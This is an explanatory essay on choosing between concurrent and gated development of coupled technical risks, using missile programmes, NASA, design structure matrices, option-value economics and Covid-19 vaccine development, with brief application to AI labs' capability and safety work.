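# Concurrent or gated development when technical risks depend on each other

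## What concurrent and gated development are, and when the choice arises

Large technical projects usually pass through stages, such as research, design, construction and testing. In gated development, each stage starts only after the previous one has passed its gate, a decision point that requires specified evidence before work can continue. In concurrent development, people work on stages at the same time, even though at least one stage needs results from another. Engineers and governments have debated the two approaches since the mid-twentieth century, and companies that build advanced AI systems now face a similar choice.

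A gate is a point in a plan where somebody must be able to stop the project. NASA's handbook describes the boundaries between project phases as natural points for a go or no-go decision. A project that fails one may go back to be redesigned, or it may end. Managers may also let a project through with "liens", conditions that the team must clear within an agreed time, so even a gated project can move ahead on incomplete evidence.

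The choice between concurrent and gated development arises only when the stages depend on each other, because otherwise there is no technical reason to hold one back. The dependence is one-way when only one task needs information from the other. For example, the builders of a factory need to know the size of the product, but the product's designers can finish without the factory. Tasks are coupled when each needs information from the other. The weight of an aircraft's engine affects how strong the wing must be, and the drag of the wing affects how powerful the engine must be. Waiting resolves a one-way dependence, though slowly, but not a coupled one, because whichever team goes first has to guess the other's answer.

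### Overlap and parallel approaches

People use "parallel" for two practices that have little in common. One is overlap, which means running two dependent stages partly at the same time. The other is parallel approaches, which means pursuing several different solutions to one problem at once, when any one of them would do. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Abernathy and Rosenbloom's standard definition of parallel approaches: "the simultaneous pursuit of two or more distinct approaches to a single task".

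Suppose a company wants to sell a new battery. Its engineers need twelve months to develop the cell and another twelve to build the production line, whose machines depend on the cell's size and chemistry. If the line team waits until the cell is finished, the project takes 24 months. If the team starts at month six, using its best guess about the cell, the two stages overlap by six months and the line is ready at month 18.

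The line team's first six months are work at risk, which the company pays for before it knows whether the work is usable. If the finished cell differs from the guess, the team faces rework, which means doing part of the job again because something it relied on has changed. Three months of rework push the finish to month 21, and six months push it to month 24, which eliminates the time saved by starting early.

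The line team had done six months of work when the cell was finished. If it throws away all of that work and nothing else, it finishes on the same day as a team that waited, though it spends more money. It finishes later only if it makes an error that takes longer to undo than to make, or one that nobody notices in time. For example, if nobody notices the mismatch until month 15 and it ruins the whole line, the team loses nine months of work and the project ends at month 27.

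Companies use parallel approaches for a different reason, which is doubt that a single approach will work. Suppose the company pays two teams to develop cells with rival chemistries over the same twelve months, while the line team waits. Each cell has a 50% chance of working, independent of the other. The project still takes 24 months, but the chance of having a usable cell at month twelve rises from 50% to 75%. Parallel approaches save time only compared with trying the chemistries in turn, which would eventually give the same 75% chance of a usable cell, but with a 25% chance of finishing only at month 36.

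| Plan | Months to finish | Months of team work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Cell, then line | 24 | 24 |
| Six months of overlap, no rework | 18 | 24 |
| Six months of overlap, three months of rework | 21 | 27 |
| Six months of overlap, six months of rework | 24 | 30 |
| Two rival cells, then line | 24 | 36 |

The company pays for the second cell team in every case, but overlap costs extra only if the guess was wrong. A company can do both at once, but rival cells make overlap harder because a line team that starts early must either choose one chemistry or design for both.

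In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, Abernathy and Rosenbloom consider a manager who cannot yet tell which approach is best. Pursuing several at once gives the manager better information for the decision and a hedge against a bad outcome. Lenfle traces the idea to earlier work by economists at the RAND Corporation, who criticised the US Air Force in the 1950s for specifying entire systems before development began. One of them, Nelson, argued in 1959 that parallel approaches suit a project that lacks both the knowledge to choose with confidence and the time to try the candidates in turn. RAND's researchers also found that the benefit of an extra approach drops quickly beyond three or four. Nelson added in a footnote that if time is not of major importance, a project should do more background research before starting development, which applies to overlap as well.

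### How phases became the standard

The projects that managers now credit with founding their discipline started new phases before earlier ones had ended. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, pursued rival ways of making bomb material and skipped the pilot stage between research and full-scale production. In the 1950s General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, made overlap a doctrine called "concurrency". Design, production, testing, facility preparation and training had been done in sequence, and according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Gen. Bernard A. Schriever*, he made them simultaneous. By October 1954 the programme had a calendar of "decision dates" which, as Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it, covered the missile's components together with their ground test installations and the training programme.

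Schriever also used parallel approaches. He hired separate contractors for each major subsystem of two missiles, Atlas and Titan, as insurance against the failure of any one firm, according to the historian Jack Neufeld, who is quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020). Critics objected that Titan merely duplicated Atlas and doubled the basic cost. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that its defenders saw a second missile as the most practical way to test alternative solutions. Overlapping the work caused a different problem, because a change in one part could upset work already under way on all the others. If a turbopump vibrated more than its specification allowed, engineers might have to redesign the engines, the structure and even the nuclear warhead, according to the same magazine.

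Concurrency produced working missiles but also removed checks. In the foreword to Johnson (2002), *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation, 1945–1965*, the Air Force historian Richard Hallion blames the loss of "necessary checks and balances" for a series of flight-test failures and cost overruns. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, took over Schriever's procedures and used them to centralise control.

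NASA had its own reasons to define projects more fully before building hardware. NASA's history *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* reproduces figures from a 1969 staff review of project costs. In four unmanned programmes begun in 1959 and 1960, costs grew by a factor of four to five, mainly because nobody had settled the spacecraft's design or defined the experiments. In three programmes where engineers had designed the spacecraft before the project began, final costs were only 1.1 to 1.3 times the estimate.

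The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of early design. Two of those three programmes, Relay and Syncom, were small. The Applications Technology Satellite is better evidence, because its first estimate, $109 million, was close to the $116 million for Surveyor, a series of Moon landers. The cost of each Applications Technology Satellite rose by about a third, while the cost of each Surveyor quadrupled. But landing on the Moon was harder, and some of Surveyor's problems would probably have remained after any amount of study on paper.

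In October 1965 NASA issued a directive on "phased project planning" with four phases: advanced studies, project definition, design, and development with operations. NASA had already been phasing its planning, though managers had often gone almost directly from a feasibility study to approving full-scale hardware. According to NASA's history, the main aims of the directive were to make practice uniform and to give management at least one more point at which to intervene. Detailed instructions took almost three more years. In its *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968), NASA told its officials to adapt the phases to each case, but not to use that freedom to make major changes. Many line officials never understood or used the system.

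Phased development has a separate history among manufacturers of ordinary products. In *Stage-gate systems* (1990), Cooper, a professor of business, named the practice of dividing work into stages, with gates between them, from the first idea to the launch. Firms were developing products ad hoc, many of the products failed, and he wanted to bring order to the process. Cooper and Kleinschmidt, in *New product processes at leading industrial firms*, connect the adoption of formal processes with high risks and failure rates, and report how the new processes performed at companies such as IBM and General Motors. Cooper has since complained that people misread him, and in his later article *Perspective* he denies that stage-gate is linear or rigid.

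### What the discipline lost, and what it gained

Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, regard project management's turn to phases as a mistake. The founding projects, they argue, had missions beyond what anyone could do at the time, so their managers could not define the system at the outset and then execute a plan. Instead, the managers ran parallel trials and chose the best, and they modified solutions by trial and error. Researchers had documented and explained this by the end of the 1950s. Then McNamara's reforms oriented project management towards control. The codes of the Department of Defense and NASA made this the standard, and the Project Management Institute, a professional body, taught it to a generation of managers. Lenfle and Loch think the discipline ended up in an "order taker niche", carrying out moderately novel projects whose missions others had already made clear. In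 the working paper behind the article, which Lloyd (2013) quotes in *Lost Roots of Project Management*, they report that experienced managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how the Manhattan Project was run.

This is a convincing correction to the founding legend. A study of the Navy's Polaris missile, quoted in NASA's history, even concluded that the planning technique for which Polaris became famous was about "as effective technically as rain dancing", and that its use was to persuade outsiders that the programme was well run. But the founding projects differed more than the thesis suggests. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, found that Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, while the Manhattan Project explored different solutions at once.

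Lenfle and Loch's account is weaker on why anyone wanted control. The flight test failures were real, and the Air Force had begun to tighten its methods before McNamara arrived. Johnson presents configuration control, which requires engineers to get approval for each design change and record it, as a response to failures in the missile programme, and he considers it necessary for virtually any development project. The account also has a selection problem, because a project that skipped its phases and collapsed would not be credited with founding a discipline. Lenfle and Loch conceded in *Has Megaproject management lost its way* (2017) that some of the old successes may not be repeatable by the old methods, because huge projects then served national priorities and had fewer parties to satisfy.

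### Four conditions for building early

Advocates of gated and concurrent development can both be right, but about different projects. Gthe phases of gated development keep people from committing money to a design that nobody has worked out, and they do this well when more study would work it out. The argument for building before the risks are resolved is convincing when four testable conditions hold.

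1. The risks are coupled, so that study in isolation cannot settle them. Rocket vibration was like this. Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo*, explains that it affected electrical and mechanical connections throughout the vehicle, so that no single specialist could fix it, and that engineers could test for the vibrations caused by sloshing fuel only in flight.

2. Delay is costly. The extreme case is a closing window, a period after which success is worth much less or is impossible. Without some such pressure, Nelson's advice to do more research first is hard to fault.

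3. The project can rework its mistakes at a bearable price. The battery company can replace some machines. The builders of a probe that fails on its way to Mars cannot repair it.

4. No irreversible harm follows from being wrong. Irreversible harm is damage, above all to people outside the project, that no later rework can repair. If the battery company guesses wrong about its production line, the company pays. If it guesses wrong about whether the cell catches fire and sells it anyway, its customers pay, and a budget for rework does not help them.

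Coupled risks and costly delay are reasons to start early, and the other two conditions determine whether the project may do so. A project without coupled risks can still gain from overlap, as the battery company did, but its managers are then overlapping work to save time and cannot claim that waiting would have taught them nothing.

An AI lab might claim to meet all four conditions. It does capability work, which makes AI systems able to do more, and safety work, which aims to make them behave as intended and to limit the harm they can do. Its managers could say that the two depend on each other, because safety researchers need a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to study how such models go wrong, and the developers of the next model need what those researchers find. They could also say that delay is harmful because less careful rivals will not wait, that engineers can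 retrain or withdraw a faulty model, and that tests will catch the dangerous faults before the model leaves the lab.

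## Checking whether the technical risks really depend on each other

A project's managers can check the first of the four conditions, that the risks are coupled, before they pay to build anything. The check is worthwhile because people on a complicated project easily come to believe that everything depends on everything else. In *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, Smith and Eppinger (1995) studied car brake design at General Motors. The brakes had more than 100 design parameters, but only 28 of them formed a coupled group.

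### Filling in the matrix

The managers first write each unknown as a question with a definite answer, such as "how much heat does the cell give off?". Then they take the unknowns in pairs and ask whether the people working on one need the answer to the other. In *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993) put this question to engineers rather than their managers to learn how design parameters affect each other. They recorded the answers in a design structure matrix, a table devised earlier by Steward, with a row and a column for every task. A mark means that the task in that row needs information from the task in that column.

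Suppose the battery company now wants to sell a complete battery pack. It has to design a cell, a cooling system, a charger and a production line for the cells. The cooling team needs to know how much heat the cell gives off, and the cell team needs to know how much heat the cooling can remove, because that limits how hard the cell can run. The charger team needs to know the cell's voltage, and the production team needs to know the cell's size and chemistry.

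| Task | Needs cell | Needs cooling | Needs charger | Needs line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | – | X | | |
| Cooling | X | – | | |
| Charger | X | | – | |
| Line | X | | | – |

The charger and the line are independent, since neither has a mark in the other's row. The cell and the line have one mark between them, so only one depends on the other. The cell and the cooling each have a mark in the other's row, so they are coupled. The company therefore has a technical reason to develop the cell and the cooling together, but its only reason to start the line early is to save time.

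Dependencies can form a loop through three or more tasks, so checking each pair is not enough. If task A needs B, B needs C and C needs A, each pair depends in only one direction, but no task can go first without a guess. Yassine and Braha (2003), in *Complex Concurrent Engineering and the Design Structure Matrix Method*, give the example of a heat exchanger, in which the temperature, the heat flow and the heat transfer coefficient all depend on each other. The designer guesses a temperature, uses it to calculate the heat flow, then the coefficient, then a new temperature, and repeats the calculations until the temperature stops changing much.

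To find such loops, planners reorder the tasks, moving each row together with its column, to get as many marks as possible below the diagonal. If the rows and columns follow the order of work, a mark above the diagonal means that a task needs an answer that does not exist yet, so its team has to assume one. Groups of tasks that keep a mark above the diagonal in every order are coupled. In the battery table, putting the cooling first only replaces one mark above the diagonal with another.

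Ordinary planning charts hide mutual dependence between tasks. Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1989) point out in *Organizing the Tasks in Complex Design Projects* that the usual network charts cannot contain a loop, so a planner must either combine the coupled tasks into one large task or leave the coupling out. A plan can therefore look sequential even when its tasks depend on each other.

The opposite mistake is to mark every faint influence, until the whole project looks like a single loop. To avoid this, Eppinger and colleagues grade each dependence. It is high if a team needs the information to begin, medium if it needs the information to finish, and low if it needs the information only to check that the results are compatible. They also treat a dependence as weak when the information is vital but lies within predictable limits, because the team can start from a good guess. They estimate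 that someone who knows the whole process would need a month to build a matrix of about 50 tasks. If an AI lab says its safety work and capability work are coupled, its staff could record those dependences in the same kind of table.

### Whether the rework dies away

A design structure matrix identifies the loops but not how many times the teams will have to repeat them. Smith and Eppinger replaced the marks in the matrix with numbers and called the result a work transformation matrix. Each number is a rework fraction, the amount of new work that one unit of work on a task creates for another task. In their model, every team works in every round, the work done in one round determines the rework in the next, and the fractions never change.

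One example is a simplified camera, where task A is designing the viewfinder and task B is designing the body. Each unit of work on A creates 0.3 units for B, and each unit on B creates 0.4 units for A. Each team starts with one unit of work, which is its entire original job.

| Round | Work on A | Work on B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First rework | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Second rework | 0.120 | 0.120 |
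| Third rework | 0.048 | 0.036 |
| Fourth rework | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| All later rounds | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Total | 1.59 | 1.48 |

The viewfinder team does 59% more work than it would have done with perfect information from the start, and the body team does 48% more. The work shrinks over successive rounds because a change is multiplied by both fractions before it returns to the team that made it, so every two rounds multiply each team's work by 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.12. With two tasks, the process settles only if this product is below one.

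Now suppose the fractions are 1.25 and 0.9. Their product is 1.125, so each team's work grows by an eighth every two rounds. After ten rounds each team has 1.8 units of work, almost twice its original job, and the amount is still rising. A single fraction above one is not enough to cause this growth. With fractions of 1.25 and 0.5, the product is 0.625 and the process settles, but only after the teams have done four and six times their original work, which can still be ruinous.

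The same calculation works for any number of tasks. Write R for the table of rework fractions, and uₜ for the list of work on each task in round t. Then

uₜ₊₁ = R uₜ

and the total work over all rounds is

U = u₀ + R u₀ + R² u₀ + … = (I − R)⁻¹ u₀,

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite if every eigenvalue of R has a magnitude below one. The largest eigenvalue, λ, is the average factor by which the work shrinks or grows per round in the long run, so the condition is |λ| < 1. For two tasks λ is the square root of the product of the fractions, which is 0.35 for the viewfinder and the body and 1.06 for the runaway pair. There is also a quick check that needs no eigenvalues. If the fractions in every row add up to less than one, or if those in every column do, the process settles. Some processes fail this check and settle anyway, as the pair with 1.25 and 0.5 does.

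The complete camera example has two more coupled tasks, the shutter and the film mechanism. Its largest eigenvalue is 0.674, even though none of its fractions is above 0.5 and no pair's product is above 0.12. The totals for the viewfinder and the body rise from about 1.5 units each to 3.76 and 3.60 because changes also reach them through the other two tasks, an effect that checking the pairs one by one would miss.

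If a process does not settle, Smith and Eppinger take it as a sign that the specification has no feasible solution or that the designers will not compromise. They think it might then be right to abandon the project or change the specification. Estimated numbers are weak support for that conclusion. For the brakes, they asked engineers how important each piece of information was, then assigned 0.5 to a strong dependence, 0.25 to a medium one and 0.05 to a weak one. They point out that multiplying every fraction by the same number does not change which tasks contribute most to the slowest loop. But it can change whether the work ever ends. If the camera's fractions were 50% larger, its largest eigenvalue would rise from 0.674 to 1.01.

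Other researchers object to the model's arithmetic. *Convergence Analysis and Iteration Estimation for a Coupled Design Process With Overlap in Redesign* criticises the model for allowing redesign to exceed the original job, and for ignoring that one round of redesign can deal with several changes at once. For both reasons, the model may class a process as unstable when it would settle. *Sufficiency Condition for Stability of a Fully Coupled Design Process* proposes a version in which redesign never exceeds the original workload. This correction is fair, but some projects would still not settle. With this limit, one team in the runaway pair repeats all of its work in every round and the other repeats 90%, so the work stops growing but does not end.

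A more serious limitation is that Smith and Eppinger assume the tasks and the links between them are known and stay the same. They consider this reasonable for a firm doing familiar work, such as brake design, but less so for a completely new or rapidly changing technology. But people most often argue for building early when the technology is new. On such a project, the model is more useful for identifying which loops to worry about than for predicting how much work they will cause.

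### How solved problems come back

Smith and Eppinger also assume that every team learns the others' results after each round. In *Information hiding in product development*, Yassine, Joglekar and colleagues (2003) asked what happens when some of those results arrive late. They call it "design churn" when the number of unsolved problems does not fall steadily, so that the project seems to be on schedule and then falls behind again.

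Their model has a local team, which designs the parts, and a system team, which makes the parts fit together. The local team reports its progress at every step. The system team replies only at fixed intervals, so between replies the local team works from old information. The model excludes other causes of churn, such as unreliable tests, changes in what customers want, and managers who move staff from one emergency to the next. Any churn in the model therefore comes from the links between tasks and the delay in the replies.

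The model was applied to the design of a car's interior. Engineers told stylists every week which designs were infeasible, but the stylists sent back new surface data, scanned from clay models, only about every six weeks. Suppose the engineers move a door panel in week one, and the stylists reshape the surface beside it in week two. The engineers don't see the new surface until week six. By then they have closed several problems using the old surface, and some of those reopen.

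The test for whether such a process settles is like Smith and Eppinger's but covers a whole cycle of replies. The researchers multiply together the matrices for each step of the cycle, and the eigenvalues of the product must all have a magnitude below one. If the largest magnitude is exactly one, the problems can go up and down indefinitely without growing or dying away. For the car interior, the largest eigenvalue was 0.9943 per week. The process settles, but so slowly that about 74% of the slowest-settling work remains after the 52 weeks allotted for the design. In the model, the design is late even without changes from outside the project.

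Yassine and colleagues tried three remedies: finishing more work per week, weakening the links between parts, and sending information more often. Updates every six weeks led to about 10% more total work than weekly updates. In their calculations, sending frequent updates on only the three most troublesome parts, and updates on the rest every six weeks, was better than sending frequent updates on everything.

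These results show that delay can cause churn, but not how much of the churn in real projects comes from delay. The researchers took the strengths of the links from a survey of staff and did not try to reproduce the car programme's actual history. They also left out changes in the programme's direction, which the people involved considered a critical source of their difficulties. In the model's favour, the three parts it ranked as most troublesome were also the three that the company's engineers ranked as most complex.

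Churn can also change the result of a gate review. The number of open problems is lowest just before new information arrives and rises sharply when it arrives, so a project can pass a review in week five that it would fail in week seven.

### Removing the coupling before deciding to build

A loop in the matrix comes from a particular plan of work, which managers can often change. Cutting one link can be enough to break the loop. In the runaway pair, suppose the team with the fraction of 0.9 finds a way to stop creating rework for the other team. The process then ends after one round of rework, with totals of 1 and 2.25 units.

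Teams can cut a link by fixing the interface. They agree at the start on the values that matter to both, such as how much heat the cooling will remove (say, 500 watts), and each team designs to those values. Eppinger and colleagues describe this as adding an earlier task to the project, in which the parties settle how their parts will fit together. But the teams choose the values when they know least. If they choose badly, they must either accept a worse product or reopen the agreement after both have built on it.

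Another way to check is to use a stand-in for the missing part. Eppinger and colleagues compared two firms that were developing nearly identical instrument clusters for General Motors. One firm designed the casing, wiring and optics together, and needed five to ten rounds and up to six months before it could make tools for a first prototype. The other designed only the casing and optics together and put crude wiring in its first prototype. It needed two rounds and a few weeks, and its final product was also better. Two firms are not much evidence, since they may have differed in other ways, but Eppinger and colleagues' explanation is plausible. The wiring had little effect on the other two parts, the designers of those parts already knew its basic constraints, and crude wiring was easy to replace. A stand-in for a part that strongly affects the others would have misled the designers.

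Safety margins work when a team knows the range of a value but not the value itself. If an aircraft's engine will weigh between four and five tonnes, the wing designers can plan for five and won't have to start again wherever in that range the weight falls. But the margin makes the wing heavier, and a heavier wing needs a more powerful engine, so a generous margin in the wing can use up the margin in the engine. The margin also gives no protection if the engine weighs six tonnes.

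Prototypes and simulations usually make each round of the loop faster without removing the loop, which can be nearly as good as removing it. Smith and Eppinger note that a project can speed up a coupled design with either fewer rounds or quicker ones. The brake engineers could have made their rounds quicker by predicting the brakes' performance with mathematical models. But they did not understand many of the interactions well enough to do that, so they relied on slow and costly experiments.

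After each change, the managers should fill in the matrix again. If no loop remains, they can no longer use coupling to justify building early. If one remains, they know which tasks it contains and can plan the others as usual.

### Which risks only the assembled system can reveal

Managers sometimes assume a risk can't be studied in isolation when nobody has tried. They can check by describing the failure they fear and asking what must be present for it to happen. If the part can fail alone, they should test it alone. If the failure also needs something from outside the part, such as heat or vibration, and they know how strong that influence could be, engineers can reproduce its extremes on a test bench. If nobody knows the range, or if the influence changes in response to the part, only a test of the assembled system will answer the question.

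The brakes contain examples of both. Brake linings wear quickly when they get hot. A cheap bench test can measure how fast a given lining wears at 400 degrees. It is much harder to find out in isolation whether the lining will reach 400 degrees, because that depends on the rotor, the airflow under the car and the braking force, all of which the engineers were still choosing. "The linings may wear out" is therefore two risks, and the team can settle one of them before it builds a car. Squeal, by contrast, arises when friction makes the rotor and nearby structures resonate, so a test of the lining alone would leave out the parts that make the noise.

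The bench test should come first even when it cannot answer every question. If the lining fails at a temperature any car would reach, the company has no reason to build the rest of that design.

Even when a risk appears only in the assembled system, a team may be able to test that system before users have it. For example, a prototype car on a test track has all the parts that can squeal. Sloshing rocket fuel was a harder case because engineers had to test it in flight. People who say they must build in order to learn should therefore also name the smallest and safest thing they could build to get the answer.

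### Whether coupling is a reason to work at the same time

Teams whose work is coupled cannot follow a clean sequence, but they can take turns instead of working simultaneously, as the designer of the heat exchanger does with the three unknowns. Yassine and Braha describe the simultaneous alternative, which is to guess all three values, calculate all three at once and then compare.

The viewfinder and the body illustrate the tradeoff between time and work. Suppose that one unit of work takes one month, and that teams working simultaneously exchange results at the end of each round. They finish in about 1.6 months and do 3.07 units of work. If the body team goes first and the teams then alternate, they take about 2.5 months but do only 2.48 units, because the viewfinder team never works without a body design to look at. Simultaneous work therefore takes 36% less time but requires 24% more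 work, which is worthwhile when a deadline is close but not when nobody is waiting for the camera.

The advantage also depends on quick communication. If the two teams exchange results only occasionally, both will keep building on old ones, as the car engineers did. Yassine and colleagues warn that badly planned feedback can make a process unstable by creating more rework than the teams can handle.

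When the rework fractions are too high, the tasks never finish, whether the teams work simultaneously or take turns. For the pair with fractions of 1.25 and 0.9, each full exchange multiplies the remaining work by 1.125. These two tasks are more tightly coupled than the viewfinder and the body, yet the case for starting both at once is weaker. The managers would first have to weaken a link or relax the specification, and if they can do neither, they should stop.

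## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of starting early

Once managers know which risks depend on each other, they still have to decide whether to wait for a test result or start building without it. Waiting takes time, and the value of that time depends on the kind of deadline the project faces. Starting early may cause rework or irreversible harm.

### What a month of delay costs

A fixed deadline is a date that nobody on the project can move. Earth and Mars are well placed for a flight only about every 26 months, so a probe that misses its launch by a few weeks has to wait about two years for the next opportunity. Delay can be harmless if the project still meets the deadline. If the probe will be ready four months before the launch, its engineers can spend three of those months on another test and still launch on time.

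Other projects face a steady risk of losing their opportunity, because in any month a rival may patent the invention or a sponsor may withdraw. If h is the monthly risk, the opportunity survives for d months with probability e^(−hd). At 2% a month, it has a 79% chance of surviving a year, and each month of waiting lowers the chance slightly.

Sometimes waiting leaves the opportunity open, but losses accumulate in the meantime. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts American deaths from Covid-19 at about 449,000 by early February 2021. That is an average of well over 1,000 a day since the first recorded US cases. A vaccine that arrived a month later would still have been useful but would have saved fewer people.

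Some deadlines exist only because somebody announced them. Officials chose January 2021 as the target for the first doses from Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Missing it by four weeks would have meant four more weeks of deaths, as any delay of that length would, and some embarrassment. To judge how much such a date matters, managers can ask what would be different the day after they missed it. The answer is more complicated when a rival is hurrying only because the project is, as may happen between AI labs. Part of the risk h then comes from the project's own speed, and an agreement to slow down could lower it.

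Delay can also be harmless at first and become harmful later. When physicists set up the Los Alamos laboratory in 1943 to design the first atomic bombs, they had about two years before the factories could supply enough uranium-235 or plutonium for an explosion. After that, the laboratory had to count every month's delay as a loss to the war, according to *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961).

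### What waiting is worth when nobody can undo the commitment

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying a problem in conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and an article by Henry (1974) analyze when to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the problem to two periods. An agency can develop the land now or later, and it learns how much each use of the land is worth at the start of the second period.

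Suppose the land will be worth 50 in the second period if it is still wild. If it is developed, it will be worth either 100 or 20, with equal probability. The average for development is 60, so an agency that looks only at averages prefers to develop. An agency that waits can develop if the value turns out to be 100 and keep the land wild if it turns out to be 20. It ends up with 100 or 50, an average of 75. Waiting is worth 15 more than developing at once, so developing at once makes sense only if it earns more than 15 extra in the first period.

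Write W for the second-period value of wild land and D for that of developed land. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D]),

where E means the average over everything that might happen. It is never negative, because an agency that knows more can always do what it would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, since the agency in the example cares only about averages. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, nevertheless put averages in place of the uncertain benefits and so left this value out.

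Dixit and Pindyck reached an equivalent result for business investment in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose the battery company can build a production line for $100 million. At today's prices the line would earn $10 million a year, starting immediately. Next year the price of batteries is equally likely to rise or fall by half, and it will then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the line is worth $110 million on average, so building it now brings an expected profit of $10 million.

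If the company waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen. The line is then worth $165 million, for a profit of $65 million. If the price has fallen, the company doesn't build and avoids a loss of $45 million. The average profit is $32.5 million, or $29.5 million in today's money, which is almost three times the profit from building now. The gain comes from learning the price before deciding whether to build. A company committed to building next year whatever the price would expect a profit of only $9.1 million in today's money, slightly less than if it built now.

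Fisher shows that the conservation model and the investment model have the same mathematical form. Postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and is still free to act on it. The OECD therefore lists uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn among the conditions an analyst must find before adding a value for waiting. A manager who wants to wait should be able to name the test, the date of its result and the decision it could change.

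### A rule for starting early

Waiting is also irreversible when an opportunity is limited in time, because a project that misses it cannot get it back. A simple rule compares this loss with the cost of an early mistake. The rule only illustrates the trade-off, since real projects rarely have reliable values for all the quantities involved.

Suppose a pending test takes d months and succeeds with probability p. Delivering at the early date is worth V. If the project starts now and the test fails, it loses K. Starting before the result also adds a probability q of irreversible harm of size H. The expected value of starting now is

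pV − (1 − p)K − qH.

A project that waits builds only after a success, so it never pays K. But the opportunity may have gone by then, which leaves an expected value of

pVe^(−hd).

Subtracting one from the other gives the rule. The project should start early if

p × V × (1 − e^(−hd)) > (1 − p) × K + q × H.

If p = 0.6, V = 100, h = 0.02, d = 12 and K = 15, the probability of losing the opportunity during the test is 21%. Starting early therefore gains 0.6 × 100 × 0.213, or about 12.8, while the expected cost of rework is 0.4 × 15, or 6. The project should start early if doing so adds no risk of harm.

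If H is 1,000, ten times the value of the whole project, an added risk above about 0.7% is enough to reverse the decision, because the project has only 6.8 left after rework.

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with no added risk of harm | 12.8 | 6.0 | Start early |
| The test takes three months | 3.5 | 6.0 | Wait |
| The test has a 30% chance of success | 6.4 | 10.5 | Wait |
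| 0.5% added risk of harm | 12.8 | 11.0 | Start early |
| 1% added risk of harm | 12.8 | 16.0 | Wait |

With these figures, and no risk of harm, a project should wait for any test that takes less than about five months. Paying to shorten the test may therefore be better than either waiting or starting early.

With a fixed deadline, the term in brackets becomes one or zero. If waiting would miss the date, starting early gains the full 60. Otherwise it gains nothing, and the project has no reason to risk K. If the project set the deadline itself, the managers should use what they would actually lose by missing it, which may be close to zero.

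### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that the test result will arrive whether or not the project builds. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument for postponing relies on the same assumption. If an answer comes only from building, the value of learning it counts in favor of starting early. In the case with a 30% chance of success, starting early falls short by 4.1, so the early work would have to teach the company something worth more than 4.1. A small pilot line might teach the same thing for much less than K.

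The rule also adds K and H together as if the same people bore both. If H is the harm from a battery that catches fire, under the rule the company can accept an added risk of 0.5% for an expected gain of 1.8, while its customers bear an expected loss of 5. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for a wide margin when others bear the risk. In Saunders's view, benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not justify an action, but ten times might, and only after independent people had reviewed the case. If the company applied a tenfold margin to the harm alone, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 0.7% to 0.07%.

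A margin like this also gives some protection against errors in q, which is usually the least certain number. Nobody has statistics for an accident that has never happened, so q has to come from an argument, which may be wrong. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a million. If one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in those cases is 1%, the mistakes alone add a risk of one in 100,000, ten times what the engineers calculated.

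Managers need only good evidence of whether q is above or below the threshold. If informed people's estimates of q range from 0.01% to 3%, managers cannot use this calculation to justify starting, and they should look for a way to make the step harmless.

### How Covid-19 vaccine makers overlapped some steps and gated others

Operation Warp Speed removed much of the harm from its early steps. Simunaci, in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, reports that the programme's scientific head, Moncef Slaoui, described separating the parts of vaccine development that his team could accelerate from those it shouldn't. The programme also pursued several approaches in parallel, and by January 2021 it was supporting six vaccines, two for each of three technologies.

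Companies normally test a vaccine in animals and then in three phases of human trials. Phase 1 looks for safety problems in a small group, usually fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 typically involves dozens to hundreds, and phase 3 hundreds to thousands. GAO found that all five companies that had begun phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. At least half of the six companies GAO reviewed had started phase 1 without completing certain animal studies, some of which were still running when the vaccines reached phase 3. One company said it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it spent three weeks.

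These overlaps put volunteers as well as money at risk, so the companies kept a gate before large trials. All six first collected early data on safety and immune response from a small number of people. They also had evidence from earlier vaccines that used the same technologies. One company had more than ten previous animal toxicology studies to rely on, none of which had raised a safety concern.

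Manufacturing was a simpler decision. Companies began making doses on a large scale while the trials were still running, and in some cases the government took the financial risk. An unproven dose in a warehouse cannot injure anyone, so q was close to zero for this step, and the question was whether the time saved justified the money. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines, or roughly $29,000 for each American who had died of Covid-19 by early February. Even if the government had lost all of it, that would have been a modest price for a large reduction in deaths.

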